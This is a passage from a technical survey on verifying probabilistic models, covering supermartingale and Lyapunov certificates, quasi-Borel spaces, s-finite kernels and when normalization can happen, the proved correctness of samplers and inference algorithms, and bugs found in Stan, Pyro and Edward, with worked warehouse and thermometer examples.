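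The 2023 team used category theory to work out what a component's summary had to contain and to handle loops that run in both directions, but they say that model checking doesn't directly need the equations of their category. The Pareto-curve paper contains complete proofs "without any use of category theory", and its algorithm needs only the syntax (the list of parts and how they connect). Both teams start from a model already divided into parts. Finding a good division of an undivided MDP remains an open problem.

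### A bound instead of an answer

Ammann's reply to complexity worries was that a verifier needs only a bound. A supermartingale certificate is a good example, because it can bound a probability over an unlimited time without calculating any distribution. It is a function V that gives each state a number that is never negative, with two properties:

- V is at least 1 in every state that counts as a failure.
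- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching a failure from state x is then at most V(x). If we stop the system as soon as it fails, the average value of V never rises above V(x). Failed runs contribute at least 1 each to that average and other runs at least 0, so the fraction of runs that fail can't exceed V(x).

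Suppose a warehouse has a backlog of 5 orders. At each step the backlog grows by one with probability 0.3 and shrinks by one with probability 0.7. The process ends if it reaches 0, and a backlog of 10 is a failure. Try

V(x) = (3/7)^(10−x).

V is 1 when the backlog is 10, as required. The backlog grows with probability 0.3, which multiplies V by 7/3, and shrinks with probability 0.7, which multiplies V by 3/7. On average V is multiplied by 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so it doesn't rise on average. The chance of ever reaching 10 from 5 is therefore at most (3/7)⁵, or 0.0145, and the exact value is 0.0143. The bound is slightly high because V is still above 0 when the backlog is empty, even though the backlog can then no longer reach 10.

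That single line of arithmetic covers every state, so it would be just as short if failure meant a backlog of a million. The same bound also holds under some Knightian uncertainty, because the average multiplier stays at or below 1 as long as the probability of growth is at most 0.3, even if that probability changes at every step. At 0.35 the multiplier is about 1.10 and the certificate fails, though another function would give a weaker bound.

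An engineer, a solver or, increasingly, a neural network has to find V, and checking it is usually much easier. But the hardness theorems still apply to certificates. In Cooper's networks, a certificate that the probability is zero would prove that a formula has no solution, and most complexity theorists believe that some formulas have no short proof of this. Certificates work well for systems such as queues and thermostats, where a short formula can express why the system drifts in a safe direction.

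### Certificates that compose

The warehouse and supplier in Section 2 stayed within their ranges because each one's guarantee implied the other's assumption. Capucci and Myers give the general condition in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. The wiring between components needs its own certificate, which shows that the parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its environment, imply every part's assumptions, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole. The composed system is then certified with no further analysis of its states. They also show that a certificate for a coarse model carries over to any detailed model that maps onto it consistently. For example, a model that lists every order by customer maps onto the backlog by counting the orders, so a proof about the count would also apply to the list.

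For differential equations a yes-or-no check isn't enough, because a disturbance in one component can feed another. Capucci and Myers therefore give each coupling a "slack", the amount of one component's stability that the connection uses up. Consider two water tanks. The first tank's level is x above normal and tends back towards normal at rate x, with a disturbance a from outside, so x changes at rate −x + a. The second is y above normal and changes at rate −y + cx, where c is the strength of the connection. For each tank, the square of its deviation serves as a Lyapunov function:

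- x² changes at a rate of at most a² − x².
- y² changes at a rate of at most c²x² − y².

Their sum changes at a rate of at most a² − (1 − c²)x² − y², so the coupling removes a share c² of the first tank's stability. Three quarters remain when c is 0.5, which certifies the joined system, but none remains when c is 2, and the certificate fails.

The tanks are stable for any c, because the first settles regardless of the second. When c is 2, weighting the first tank's function by 5 repairs the proof, since 5x² + y² changes at a rate of at most 5a² − x² − y². So two valid certificates may not combine until someone adjusts them for the coupling. The adjustment takes a minute here, but in a network with hundreds of components and feedback, choosing the weights is a problem for an optimiser, and weights that work may not exist even if the system is stable.

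Capucci and Myers leave supermartingales to future work, although they expect their theory to extend to them. Supermartingales are simple to combine in some cases. If two warehouses each have a backlog of 5, adding their supermartingales shows that the chance of either backlog ever reaching 10 is at most 0.029. The warehouses needn't be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even if the same storm delays both. But each backlog must have at most a 0.3 chance of growing, whatever the other does.

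Suppose instead that staff leave the second warehouse to help the first whenever the first backlog reaches 8, and that the second backlog then grows with probability 0.4. The bound for the second warehouse assumes that the first backlog stays below 8, which is now only probable. The chance of it reaching 8 is at most (3/7)³, or 0.079. Adding the 0.0145 chance that the second backlog reaches 10 before that happens gives a bound of 0.093 for the pair. This bound is sound, but it is more than three times the earlier one because it treats every request for help as a failure. A tighter bound needs a certificate that follows both backlogs at once, which gives up some of what composition had saved.

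## Whether every probabilistic program has a well-defined meaning

A certificate bounds a probability, so it is meaningful only if the model determines that probability. A finite table or a diagram of finite tables always does, but a program may not. Suppose an engineer tests a thermometer in a tank that she knows is at exactly 20°C. The thermometer's errors are normally distributed with an unknown standard deviation σ, and her program gives σ a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The thermometer rounds to a tenth of a degree and shows 20.0. The program weights each σ by the density of that reading, which is 1/(σ√(2π)). The average of this weight over the prior is infinite, so Bayes' rule would divide by infinity and there is no posterior. If the thermometer had shown 20.1, the average weight would have been finite and the posterior well defined.

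A sampler given the reading of 20.0 would still print values of σ, which would drift towards zero without settling. Someone could estimate from them that σ is below 0.1 with probability 0.9, but no distribution exists for that estimate to describe. To exclude such cases, a verifier needs rules that assign a mathematical object to every program, and a way to tell which objects are probability distributions. It also needs the rules to show that a program keeps its meaning when a compiler rewrites it.

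### Functions as random values

Ordinary measure theory supplies the rules for programs that handle only numbers. A measurable space is a set together with a collection of subsets, called events, that can be assigned probabilities. On the real line, the usual events are the Borel sets, built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is measurable if, for every event among its outputs, the inputs it maps into that event also form an event. Otherwise, the probability that the output lands in a given range could be undefined.

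The difficulty starts when the random value is itself a function. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a regression program that draws a slope s and an intercept b from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and forms the function f(x) = sx + b. The program then conditions on noisy values of f at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 2.5, 3.8, 4.5, 6.2 and 8.0, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and returns f. The result is a distribution over functions, whose average is the line 1.34x + 0.96.

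To handle f in the usual way, we need to choose events on the set of measurable functions from the real line to itself so that the operation applying f to x is measurable. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of events achieves this. If one did, the pairs (f, x) with f(x) > 0 would form an event, which could be built in countably many steps from countably many rectangles, each pairing an event about f with an event about x. This would put the same limit, for every f, on how complicated the set of x with f(x) > 0 can be. But Borel sets come in levels of complexity with no highest level, and every Borel set is the set on which some measurable function is positive, so whatever the limit, some function exceeds it.

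The average line above came from an ordinary calculation with two numbers, s and b. A program can avoid Aumann's problem in the same way, by never treating f as a value, but then programmers have to rewrite a fitting routine written for s and b if they want to use it for polynomials. They would rather write one routine that accepts any random function.

### Quasi-Borel spaces

Heunen and colleagues solve the problem by starting from random variables instead of events. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from the real line to X, the admissible random elements. One can think of the real number as a random seed, which a random element turns into a value in X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

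- Every constant function belongs to it.
- If a random element belongs to it, so does the one that first applies a measurable function to the seed.
- If one cuts the real line into countably many Borel pieces and uses a different admissible random element on each piece, the result belongs to it.

A map between two quasi-Borel spaces is permitted if it turns admissible random elements into admissible random elements. A probability distribution on a quasi-Borel space X is an admissible random element together with an ordinary distribution for the seed. Two such pairs define the same distribution if every permitted numerical function on X has the same average under both.

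Function spaces then need little extra work. A random function α takes a seed r and returns a function α(r) from X to Y. It is admissible if the map from (r, x) to α(r)(x) is permitted. In the regression program, the seed supplies both s and b (one real number can encode two, for instance in alternate digits). The random line is admissible because s(r)x + b(r) is measurable in r and x together. Applying a function to an argument is now a permitted map. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the space of pairs (f, x) has more events than rectangles can generate.

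Most of ordinary probability still holds for quasi-Borel spaces. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that the ordinary and quasi-Borel theories agree completely over standard Borel spaces, which include the real line. Averages work as before, and independent draws can come in either order. Heunen and colleagues also prove a version of de Finetti's theorem, by which any random sequence whose order doesn't matter is a mixture of sequences of independent draws. The original theorem fails for some measurable spaces, whereas their version holds for every quasi-Borel space, but only for finite stretches of the sequence.

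Only some conditional distributions exist in the quasi-Borel setting. Let u be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let f be the function that is 1 at u and 0 everywhere else. At any point chosen without knowing u, f is 0 with probability 1. In the quasi-Borel setting, f has the same distribution as the constant function 0, though the proof is harder than this suggests because a test may inspect infinitely many points. If u had a conditional distribution given f, we could reproduce the joint distribution of f and u by drawing f first, which would always give the zero function, and then drawing u from the conditional. Then f(u) would always be 0, but it is always 1 in the original pair, so this conditional doesn't exist.

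Engineers rarely observe a whole function, though. They observe a list of readings, and then the conditional does exist. Because all the randomness comes from a real-valued seed, one can condition the seed on the readings in the ordinary way and let the random element carry the result over to X. (A later generalisation, *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021), allows other sources of randomness and drops the third condition.)

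### Weights, and lines in either order

The thermometer program weighted its random draws, as Bayesian programs generally do. Here is the warehouse manager's question in LazyPPL, a Haskell library that Dash, Kaddar and colleagues (2022) present in *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming*:

```haskell
lateGivenStockout :: Meas Bool
lateGivenStockout = do
  storm <- sample (bernoulli 0.1)
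  late  <- sample (bernoulli (if storm then 0.5 else 0.1))
  score (if late then 0.4 else 0.02)
  return late
```

The `sample` lines make random draws, and the `score` line multiplies the run's weight by the probability of the stockout the manager saw. The program's meaning is a measure, which is like a distribution except that its total need not be 1. Here "late" has weight 0.056 and "on time" has weight 0.0172.

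A kernel for such programs assigns a measure to each input. It is finite if a single finite number bounds the total measure for every input, and s-finite if it is a countable sum of finite kernels. The wider class is necessary because weights have no upper limit. If the thermometer program discards σ and returns only the word "done", it puts infinite weight on that one result. This measure is s-finite but not finite, because it is a sum of countably many measures that each put weight 1 on "done".

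S-finite kernels allow a compiler to swap independent lines. Suppose the warehouse program also drew tomorrow's fuel price, which depends on nothing else. The compiler could put that line before or after the `score` line. Scoring first saves computation, because a sampler can then abandon a run with a very low score before making the remaining draws.

For arbitrary measures, changing the order of integration can change the answer. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let y come from the measure that gives weight 1 to every point between 0 and 1, and score 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise. If we sum over y first, every x contributes 1, so the total is 1. If we average over x first, each y contributes 0, because x equals any given number with probability 0, so the total is 0. A finite measure can give positive weight to only countably many points, and the same is true of a countable sum of finite measures,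 so the measure for y is not s-finite. With s-finite measures, both orders always give the same answer, because they agree for each pair of finite pieces, and non-negative numbers have the same sum in any order.

Sam Staton proposed this semantics in 2017. Karwowski and colleagues rely on his result that a chain of s-finite kernels is also s-finite, so a program built from such lines always has an s-finite meaning. Vákár and Ong, in *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018), accept his argument that these kernels correspond exactly to programs that don't pass functions around, and add a theorem on conditionals. *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019) uses the same property to justify program rewrites that move sampling past scoring.

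### Why the division has to wait

Dividing by the total weight gives the warehouse program's posterior, with the same 0.765 for "late" as before. Dividing earlier, so that every component passes on a proper distribution, can lose evidence. For example, the stock component gives a stockout a probability of 0.4 if the delivery was late and 0.02 if it was on time. If the team responsible for that component rescales each case separately once a stockout has happened, both weights become 1. This removes the ratio of 0.4 to 0.02, which was the evidence about the delivery, so the probability that it was late stays at 0.14, its value before anyone checked the shelves.

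Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025), in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, show that this is unavoidable. If every composition ends with a division, the result depends on how the steps are grouped, so composition is not associative. They also prove that the only rule of the standard kind (a distributive law, which combines two effects such as chance and failure) treats any possibility of failure as complete failure. In the warehouse, the stock component could have produced full shelves, contradicting the observation, so this rule would return no answer.

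They also show that the grouping of three consecutive steps doesn't matter if one of the first two involves no chance or the last cannot fail. The warehouse meets none of these conditions, since the delivery and the stock are both random and the check for empty shelves can fail. The rules for shaded boxes in Jacobs and colleagues are consistent with these conditions. They allow dividing separately in parts that stand side by side, and moving a final kernel out of the box if it can't fail.

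The answer 0.14 would be right if staff emptied the shelves for a stocktake regardless of the delivery, because the manager could then learn nothing about the delivery from the empty shelves. Di Lavore and colleagues interpret early division as this kind of intervention, except that it still removes cases in which the forced result was impossible. They regard the dependence on grouping as useful because it lets one notation express both observing and intervening.

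The choice also matters when the evidence itself is uncertain. Suppose the manager has only a blurred photograph of the shelves, and "75 per cent empty" is written on it. This could mean that such a photograph is three times as likely when the shelves are empty as when they are full. Carrying all the weights to the end then gives

P(late) = 0.14 × 0.45 / (0.14 × 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.26) = 0.22,

where 0.45 = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 and 0.26 = 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98. Or it could mean that an expert, after considering everything, believes with probability 0.75 that the shelves are empty. Then one conditions on each possibility separately and averages, which gives 0.75 × 0.765 + 0.25 × 0.091 = 0.60. Statisticians call these Pearl's update and Jeffrey's update. In the programs of Di Lavore and colleagues they differ only in where the division happens. A modelling language that hides the division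 also hides which of the two a modeller has chosen.

### Observation in a partial Markov category

A Markov category cannot express a failed observation, because its law on discarding outputs would let someone erase the stock box together with the evidence. *Order in Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and colleagues, 2025) uses categories that keep copying, discarding and conditionals but drop this law. Its main example is kernels whose rows sum to at most 1. The amount by which a row falls short of 1 is the probability that the observations would have turned out differently.

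An observation uses a comparator, a box with two inputs that passes on their common value if they are equal and fails if they aren't. In the warehouse, one input is the stock wire and the other is the constant "stockout". The diagram then has a total probability of 0.0732, and dividing by it once at the end gives the posterior. If the total is 0, the update fails.

They also prove, under suitable assumptions, that updating on a piece of evidence never makes that evidence less likely. In the warehouse, the chance of a stockout is 0.0732 before the manager looks. If she sees a stockout, she updates the probability that the delivery was late to 0.765, and recomputing the chance of a stockout gives 0.765 × 0.4 + 0.235 × 0.02 = 0.311. The result holds in any category that satisfies the assumptions, so nobody needs to prove it again for each new kind of model.

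Comparators are of little use for continuous sensors, because the probability that a temperature exactly equals a reading is 0. Programs use densities instead, which can exceed 1. For a sensor with normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, the density reaches about 4. Matrices whose rows sum to at most 1 can't represent such weights, but s-finite kernels can.

### What LazyPPL can run

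LazyPPL's types distinguish distributions from weighted measures. A program of type `Prob` is a proper distribution, while one of type `Meas` may contain scores. Only `Prob` obeys the law that an unused draw can be discarded. Discarding unused draws amounts to lazy evaluation, in which a computer calculates a value only when something needs it. So a LazyPPL program can define an infinite random object and calculate only the parts that later code uses.

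In a language with lazy values, for example, a program can define an endless random sequence of times at which a trend changes, so a user can fit a curve made of straight segments without fixing the number of segments in advance. A language without lazy values needs a cut-off, say at time 10. If another modeller then doubles the speed of the clock, the curve needs change points up to time 20, and somebody has to change the cut-off by hand.

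Dash and colleagues prove that scores can't be lazy in this way. They use an infinite list of scores in which the nth score is 0 if a chosen computer program stops at step n, and 1 otherwise. The total weight is 0 if the program ever stops and 1 if it runs forever. A language that could always calculate such weights could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

Dash and colleagues run several kinds of model in the library. The regression models use straight lines, segmented lines or Gaussian processes, which are random smooth curves. Another model sorts data into clusters without fixing how many there are. Another inferred features of countries from people's judgements of how similar two countries are, and these features apparently correspond to continent and level of development. Inference repeatedly changes some of the underlying random numbers and accepts or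 rejects each change according to the weights. Dash and colleagues say that such general algorithms won't match methods designed for a particular model, and they recommend theirs for prototypes.

GenJAX and SafeStan also draw on this theory, but much of it was developed after the practice it describes. The regression program that Heunen and colleagues analyse was written in Anglican, which let users define random functions before quasi-Borel spaces were introduced.

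### How much of this a verifier needs

Quasi-Borel spaces are unnecessary for the warehouse, the transformer, the order backlog and the water tanks, because these models use numbers and finite lists, for which measure theory is enough. Measure theory also handles a random temperature profile along a pipe if the profile is continuous, because the continuous profiles form a standard Borel space. Aumann's obstruction concerns the set of all measurable functions, which few engineers need.

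Designers of a general modelling language have a better reason to care, because they want routines that accept any model or controller as an argument. They could still compile every program into a version without function values before verifying it. Heunen and colleagues accept that such a version is in some sense equivalent, but the translation has to rewrite the whole program at once, so it doesn't respect composition. Proving that the translation preserves the program's meaning also requires the original program to have a meaning. This proof isn't needed if the verifier certifies only the translated program and humans audit that version, but the translated version is probably harder to read.

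A model that only predicts forward doesn't need weights, since all its rows sum to 1. A monitor that takes in sensor data does need them, and so does any certificate that someone renews using new readings. If separate teams build the components, each component's interface has to pass on a weight as well as a distribution. Otherwise the combined model can give a late delivery a probability of 0.14 when the evidence supports 0.765, even though every component passes its own tests.

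Giving every program a meaning also doesn't guarantee that every program has a posterior. The meaning of the thermometer program is a measure with an infinite total, and the semantics of Heunen and colleagues returns an error when the total is 0 or infinite. No algorithm can detect this in advance for all programs, but a verifier can require conditions that rule it out. If the engineer assumes that σ is at least 0.01, no weight exceeds 40, and the posterior exists whatever the thermometer shows.

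## Whether inference algorithms can be proved correct

Even when a posterior exists, a verifier usually sees only the output of an algorithm that approximates it. People who call such an algorithm "verified" can mean four things:

- The algorithm targets the right distribution.
- A computer has checked the proof of that.
- The code that runs matches the algorithm in the proof.
- A run of practical length gives an accurate enough answer.

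An algorithm can have the first three properties and still report a badly wrong probability of harm, because those properties do not limit how long the algorithm takes to get close to the right answer.

### A sampler for two states

In the example of the manager who found the shelves empty, the weights were 0.056 for "late" and 0.0172 for "on time", which give posterior probabilities of 0.765 and 0.235. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can sample from this posterior without computing the total weight. At each step it proposes a new state and either moves there or stays, in which case it counts the current state again. If it always proposes the other state, it always accepts a move from "on time" to "late", because this raises the weight, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.0172/0.056 = 0.307.

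Detailed balance holds when, under the posterior, moves between any two states are equally common in both directions. Here 0.765 × 0.307 and 0.235 × 1 are both about 0.235, so a step leaves the posterior unchanged and the algorithm targets the right distribution.

If the sampler is in "late" with probability p, it is there after the next step with probability 0.693p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.307p. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from 0.765 by −0.307. A sampler that starts in "late" is there with probability 1, 0.693, 0.787 and 0.758 at successive steps, and after five steps the error is 0.0006.

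Detailed balance alone doesn't guarantee convergence to the posterior, since an algorithm that never moves satisfies it for every posterior. If the two weights were equal, our sampler would accept every proposal and alternate between the two states forever, so its probability of being in "late" would switch between 0 and 1. The usual fix is to stay put with probability one half at each step, which makes the equal-weights sampler exact after one step.

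Alternating can also be an advantage. Redrawing the state from the posterior at every step would remove the error immediately, but our sampler estimates the share of "late" more precisely in a long run because its successive states differ more often than independent draws do. A thousand steps give about the same precision as 1,890 independent draws. *Metropolized backward sampling for conditional sequential Monte Carlo* (Corenflos, 2026) uses this advantage in models whose hidden state changes over time. If the states at different times are independent, with two equally weighted candidates for each, the standard method leaves each state unchanged half the time, while one of the paper's new samplers always changes it. Corenflos proves that the new samplers update the state at least as often as the standard one at every time step. This guarantees an improvement but doesn't establish how accurate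 a given run is.

### Why convergence rates are rarely known

The factor of 0.307 came from a two-by-two table. With thirty yes-or-no unknowns, the table would have about a billion rows, and with continuous unknowns there is no finite table. In those cases, someone has to derive a rate from the shape of the posterior.

A sampler can converge very slowly and still have the same proof of detailed balance as one that converges quickly. Suppose a posterior has two separate regions, each with probability one half, and the sampler crosses between them on average once in a million steps. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶, so halving it takes about 350,000 steps. A run of 10,000 steps has a 99 per cent chance of visiting only one region.

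Proofs of useful convergence rates need strong assumptions. *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (2026) concerns a sampler that follows the gradient, adds noise and then applies the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule. A spectral gap measures how fast the error shrinks. The result assumes that minus the log-density is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. It also assumes that the slope doesn't change too quickly. Posteriors with two separate regions of high probability violate the first assumption, as do the funnel-shaped posteriors that are hard to sample in Stan. In practice, users rely on diagnostics such as R-hat instead of proofs.

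### Correct algorithms from correct parts

Practical inference algorithms combine many steps. In *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference*, Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues (2017) set out to prove each step correct separately. They represent a probabilistic program in several forms, such as a tree of its random choices, a weighted list of outcomes or a population of partly completed runs. Each form stands for a measure, and a transformation from one form to another is valid if it preserves that measure. A chain of valid transformations is also valid, so a designer can check each one once and combine them freely.

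Sequential Monte Carlo runs many copies of a program, called particles. At each observation, it pauses them and replaces the population with random copies of its members, chosen in proportion to their weights. Ścibior and colleagues prove that the weighted results are correct on average. Their proof holds for any number of particles, so it doesn't establish how many are enough.

Another theorem covers Metropolis–Hastings in general spaces, including spaces of functions. It assumes:

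- The proposal is a proper probability distribution from every state.
- The acceptance ratio for a move and the ratio for its reverse multiply to 1, as 0.307 and 3.256 do in the warehouse.
- The ratio correctly compares how often the reverse move and the move itself would be proposed, starting from the target distribution.
- The ratio for a move is zero exactly when the ratio for its reverse is zero.

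The acceptance step then preserves the target distribution. Ścibior and colleagues apply this to a sampler that works on any program. It picks a random position in the program's trace, keeps the choices before it and redraws the rest. The acceptance ratio has to correct for the length of the trace, and omitting this correction produces a subtle error.

Suppose a program decides with probability one half that a delivery is late and, only if it is late, makes a second random choice for the cause. It observes nothing, so the right probability of "late" is 0.5. The sampler picks a position in the current trace uniformly at random and reruns the program from there. A punctual trace has one choice and a late trace has two, but each also has a final position from which rerunning changes nothing, so they have two and three positions. The sampler therefore proposes moving from punctual to late with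 probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and from late to punctual with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If it accepts every proposal, it settles at a probability of 0.6 for "late". Every chain would agree on 0.6, so R-hat would not reveal the error. The correct rule accepts the move to "late" only two times in three, which restores 0.5. Ścibior and colleagues point out that an early version of this kind of sampler had a wrong acceptance ratio.

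The framework can't express how close a run gets to the posterior after a given number of steps. It also excludes algorithms that use gradients, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, the main methods of Stan and Pyro.

Ścibior, Kammar and Ghahramani (2018), in *Functional Programming for Modular Bayesian Inference*, implemented the theory as monad-bayes, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. It ran about as fast as comparable systems, although profiling showed that bookkeeping could take up to 90 per cent of the time. The modular design also makes testing easier, because a developer can replace the random sampler with exact enumeration, run a small discrete model, and check that a transformation leaves the answer unchanged. This catches errors such as a resampling step that loses the total weight, without the false alarms of a statistical test. The check does not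 show whether the algorithm converges. The library still lacked gradient methods, and Tweag (2022) described its Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as only "somewhat underway".

The code follows the proofs closely, but people translated the proofs into code by hand, which can introduce errors. The 2017 paper has an error in its own printed definitions, where a function that rescales a tree of coin tosses uses the "false" branch twice and never the "true" branch. A programmer who copied it literally would get "false" on every toss after the first. This is clearly a misprint and doesn't affect the argument, but a proof assistant would have rejected a proof about the definition as printed.

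### Guides and gradients

In languages that let users write their own guides, a badly written guide can make the inference algorithm incorrect. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2020), in *Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages*, warn that it is easy to write inference programs that appear to run correctly but return wrong results. Suppose a guide for the warehouse never proposes "late". Importance sampling then gives every draw a weight of 0.0172. Without any error message, it reports that the delivery was certainly on time and that a stockout had probability 0.0172 instead of 0.0732.

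A guide must give some probability to everything that has positive probability in the posterior, a condition called absolute continuity. Lew and colleagues give each program a trace type, which records the random choices it can make, so a checker can compare the types of the model and the guide before either runs. They prove soundness properties for inference programs that use importance sampling, sequential Monte Carlo, Markov chain Monte Carlo or variational inference. In *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021), types instead describe the protocol by which the model and the guide exchange samples, and a program can infer these types efficiently.

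These types do not distinguish good guides from bad ones. A guide that proposes "late" once in a million draws has the same type as an excellent one, but a run of 1,000 draws using it would almost certainly miss "late" and give the same wrong answer as before.

Variational inference also needs the gradient of an average, which ordinary automatic differentiation can get wrong. Suppose deliveries are late with probability θ, and the risk of a stockout is 0.4 when a delivery is late and 0.02 when it is on time. The average risk is 0.4θ + 0.02(1 − θ), so its slope in θ is 0.38. A program can estimate this risk by drawing a delivery at random and returning 0.4 or 0.02. Both are constants, so differentiating a single run gives a slope of 0. *ADEV* (2022) transforms such a program into another random program whose average output is the correct slope. At θ = 0.14, one such program returns 0.4/0.14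 = 2.86 for a late delivery and −0.02/0.86 = −0.023 for one that is on time. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.38.

The proof shows, for each construct of the language, that a program has correct derivatives if its parts do. Such results depend on conditions that allow one to swap derivatives and averages, and a user's own functions might violate them. The gradient can also be noisy. In this example a single output has a standard deviation of about 1, so the user needs about 10,000 runs to get a standard error of 0.01.

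*Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* contains a similar proof for densities. Its translation turns a program into a calculation that removes a trace's entries one by one. For the line that draws the delivery, the calculation looks up the delivery's entry, multiplies the density so far by the probability of its value, and passes on the remaining entries. If the entry is missing, the density is 0. The proof shows that the calculation always returns the density of the program's measure. However, correct densities and gradients don't guarantee that the guide ends up close to the posterior.

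Exact observations, such as that two random quantities add up to exactly 10, need more care. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) constructs posterior densities for programs with such observations, which importance sampling and Markov chain Monte Carlo can use directly. The paper uses a more restricted class of measures than the s-finite measures from the last section, because adding up the reference measures for a program's different paths can give an s-finite measure for which densities are hard to compute.

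### Proofs that a computer has checked

Michikazu Hirata, Yasuhiko Minamide and Tetsuya Sato have formalised quasi-Borel spaces and s-finite kernels in the proof assistant Isabelle. Users can write a program with random functions and conditioning as an Isabelle term and prove facts about its distribution. The formalisation gives these programs a machine-checked semantics, but it doesn't verify a fast sampler.

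Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan came closer to working software in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (2023). They built a compiler for a subset of Stan and verified several of its main stages in the proof assistant Coq, including the translation of a model into its density. In the process they found an error in Stan's reference manual. Their density theorem covers the function that a sampler uses, but not how quickly the sampler converges.

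SampCert, a library in the proof assistant Lean, goes further on a narrower problem. It generates the random noise that differential privacy adds to published statistics to protect the people in the data. Its developers proved that each draw has exactly the intended discrete Laplace or Gaussian distribution, so there is no need to prove convergence. The remaining assumptions concern the source of random bits and the translation into executable code. Amazon Web Services uses the algorithms. But the discrete Laplace and Gaussian are simple, known distributions, whereas a posterior is usually available only as a weight function whose total nobody can compute.

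Newer proofs have more existing work to build on. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes the theory of Markov kernels already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The 2026 result on the Langevin sampler builds on Mathlib, and its Lean version covers every stated result except four lemmas, which an alternative argument bypasses. An audit of 318 selected declarations found no gaps or added axioms. This is a rare machine-checked result about a sampler's speed, but it applies only to bowl-shaped problems.

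Because Lean checks each step, it matters little whether a person or an AI system wrote a proof. A person still has to compare the formal definitions and theorem statements with the paper's claims, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. The Lean package for *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* includes a guide to making this comparison.

### Bugs in working systems

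Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, searched the code histories of Stan, Pyro and Edward, another Python system, for fixed bugs. They found 455 commits that fixed code, and classed 118 of them as specific to probabilistic inference:

| Kind of bug | Edward | Pyro | Stan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or inaccurate result | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
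| Dimensions and boundary values | 11 | 14 | 13 | 38 |
| Numerical | 1 | 1 | 17 | 19 |
| Language and translation | 5 | 7 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 26 | 32 | 60 | 118 |

The counts don't mean that Stan is the least reliable, because it had nearly five times as much code as either of the others. It had about one such fix per thousand lines, while they had two or three. It was also the oldest of the three, and it has its own mathematical library, which explains most of the numerical bugs.

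The 35 bugs in the first row are the most worrying for a safety case, because they produce wrong but plausible results. Developers had counted a variable twice, left terms out of formulas, or used only the first element of a collection. Several bugs were in basic distributions such as the Bernoulli and the Cauchy, which correctness proofs for inference algorithms usually assume are correct. Proving the algorithm correct on paper would have missed most of these bugs, because the mistakes were in the code.

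Code that has been proved correct can still have numerical bugs if the proof treats computer numbers as real numbers. If a model gives each of 300 recorded stockouts a probability of 0.0732, their joint probability is about 10⁻³⁴¹. Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds this to 0, and Metropolis–Hastings then divides 0 by 0. Working with logarithms avoids the problem, but a proof about real numbers applies equally to both versions.

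Dutta and colleagues then built ProbFuzz, which fills in templates to generate small models and data, runs them on several systems, and looks for crashes and disagreements. In one model, every y was exactly seven times x. Edward, Pyro and the older system BUGS estimated a slope near 7, but Stan estimated one near 1. ProbFuzz found 67 previously unknown bugs, and developers had accepted fixes for 51 when the paper appeared. Small programs were usually enough to expose a bug. *Storm* (Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) automatically shrank 47 programs that had caused failures in Stan and Pyro, removing about half of the code.

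### Category theory's share

Category theory contributed most to the 2017 work on modular validation. Quasi-Borel spaces let Ścibior and colleagues treat programs and their random functions as values that a transformation can take as input. Synthetic measure theory, in which the usual rules of integration follow from categorical axioms, let them stay close to the standard proof of the Metropolis–Hastings theorem.

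In *A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, Cornish and Wang (2026) find that the basic notions behind such algorithms fit well in Markov categories. A sampler is reversible, meaning that it satisfies detailed balance, if it is its own backward kernel with respect to the target. A short diagrammatic proof shows that, in any Markov category, every reversible sampler preserves the target. But a full Metropolis–Hastings step is the sum of an accepted part and a rejected part, and the axioms of a Markov category provide no way to add kernels. Cornish and Wang supply one and obtain a necessary and sufficient condition for reversibility, where the theorem they started from gave only a sufficient one.

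For the warehouse, their condition is that the probability of accepting a move out of "late" must be 0.307 times the probability of accepting a move out of "on time". Probabilities of 0.307 and 1 satisfy it, but so do 0.000307 and 0.001, which give a sampler that hardly ever moves. Their theorem describes all the reversible samplers of this form, including those too slow to be useful.

Most of the work that has made software more reliable relied on methods other than category theory. Compiler verification, ordinary measure theory and automated testing found the bugs in Stan or its manual, and SampCert's guarantee is about integers and random bits. Category theory helps more when designers want to combine inference algorithms without proving each combination correct from scratch, which matters for the kind of general modelling language ARIA wants.

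When a supermartingale certificate bounds the risk, a verifier can use an unverified sampler to help find the certificate. A bug in the sampler does no harm because the verifier checks the certificate separately. A monitor that updates its beliefs from sensor readings usually has no such check, so it needs either a model small enough for exact inference or a sampler with a proven convergence rate for that model.

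## Whether error bounds survive when approximate models are composed

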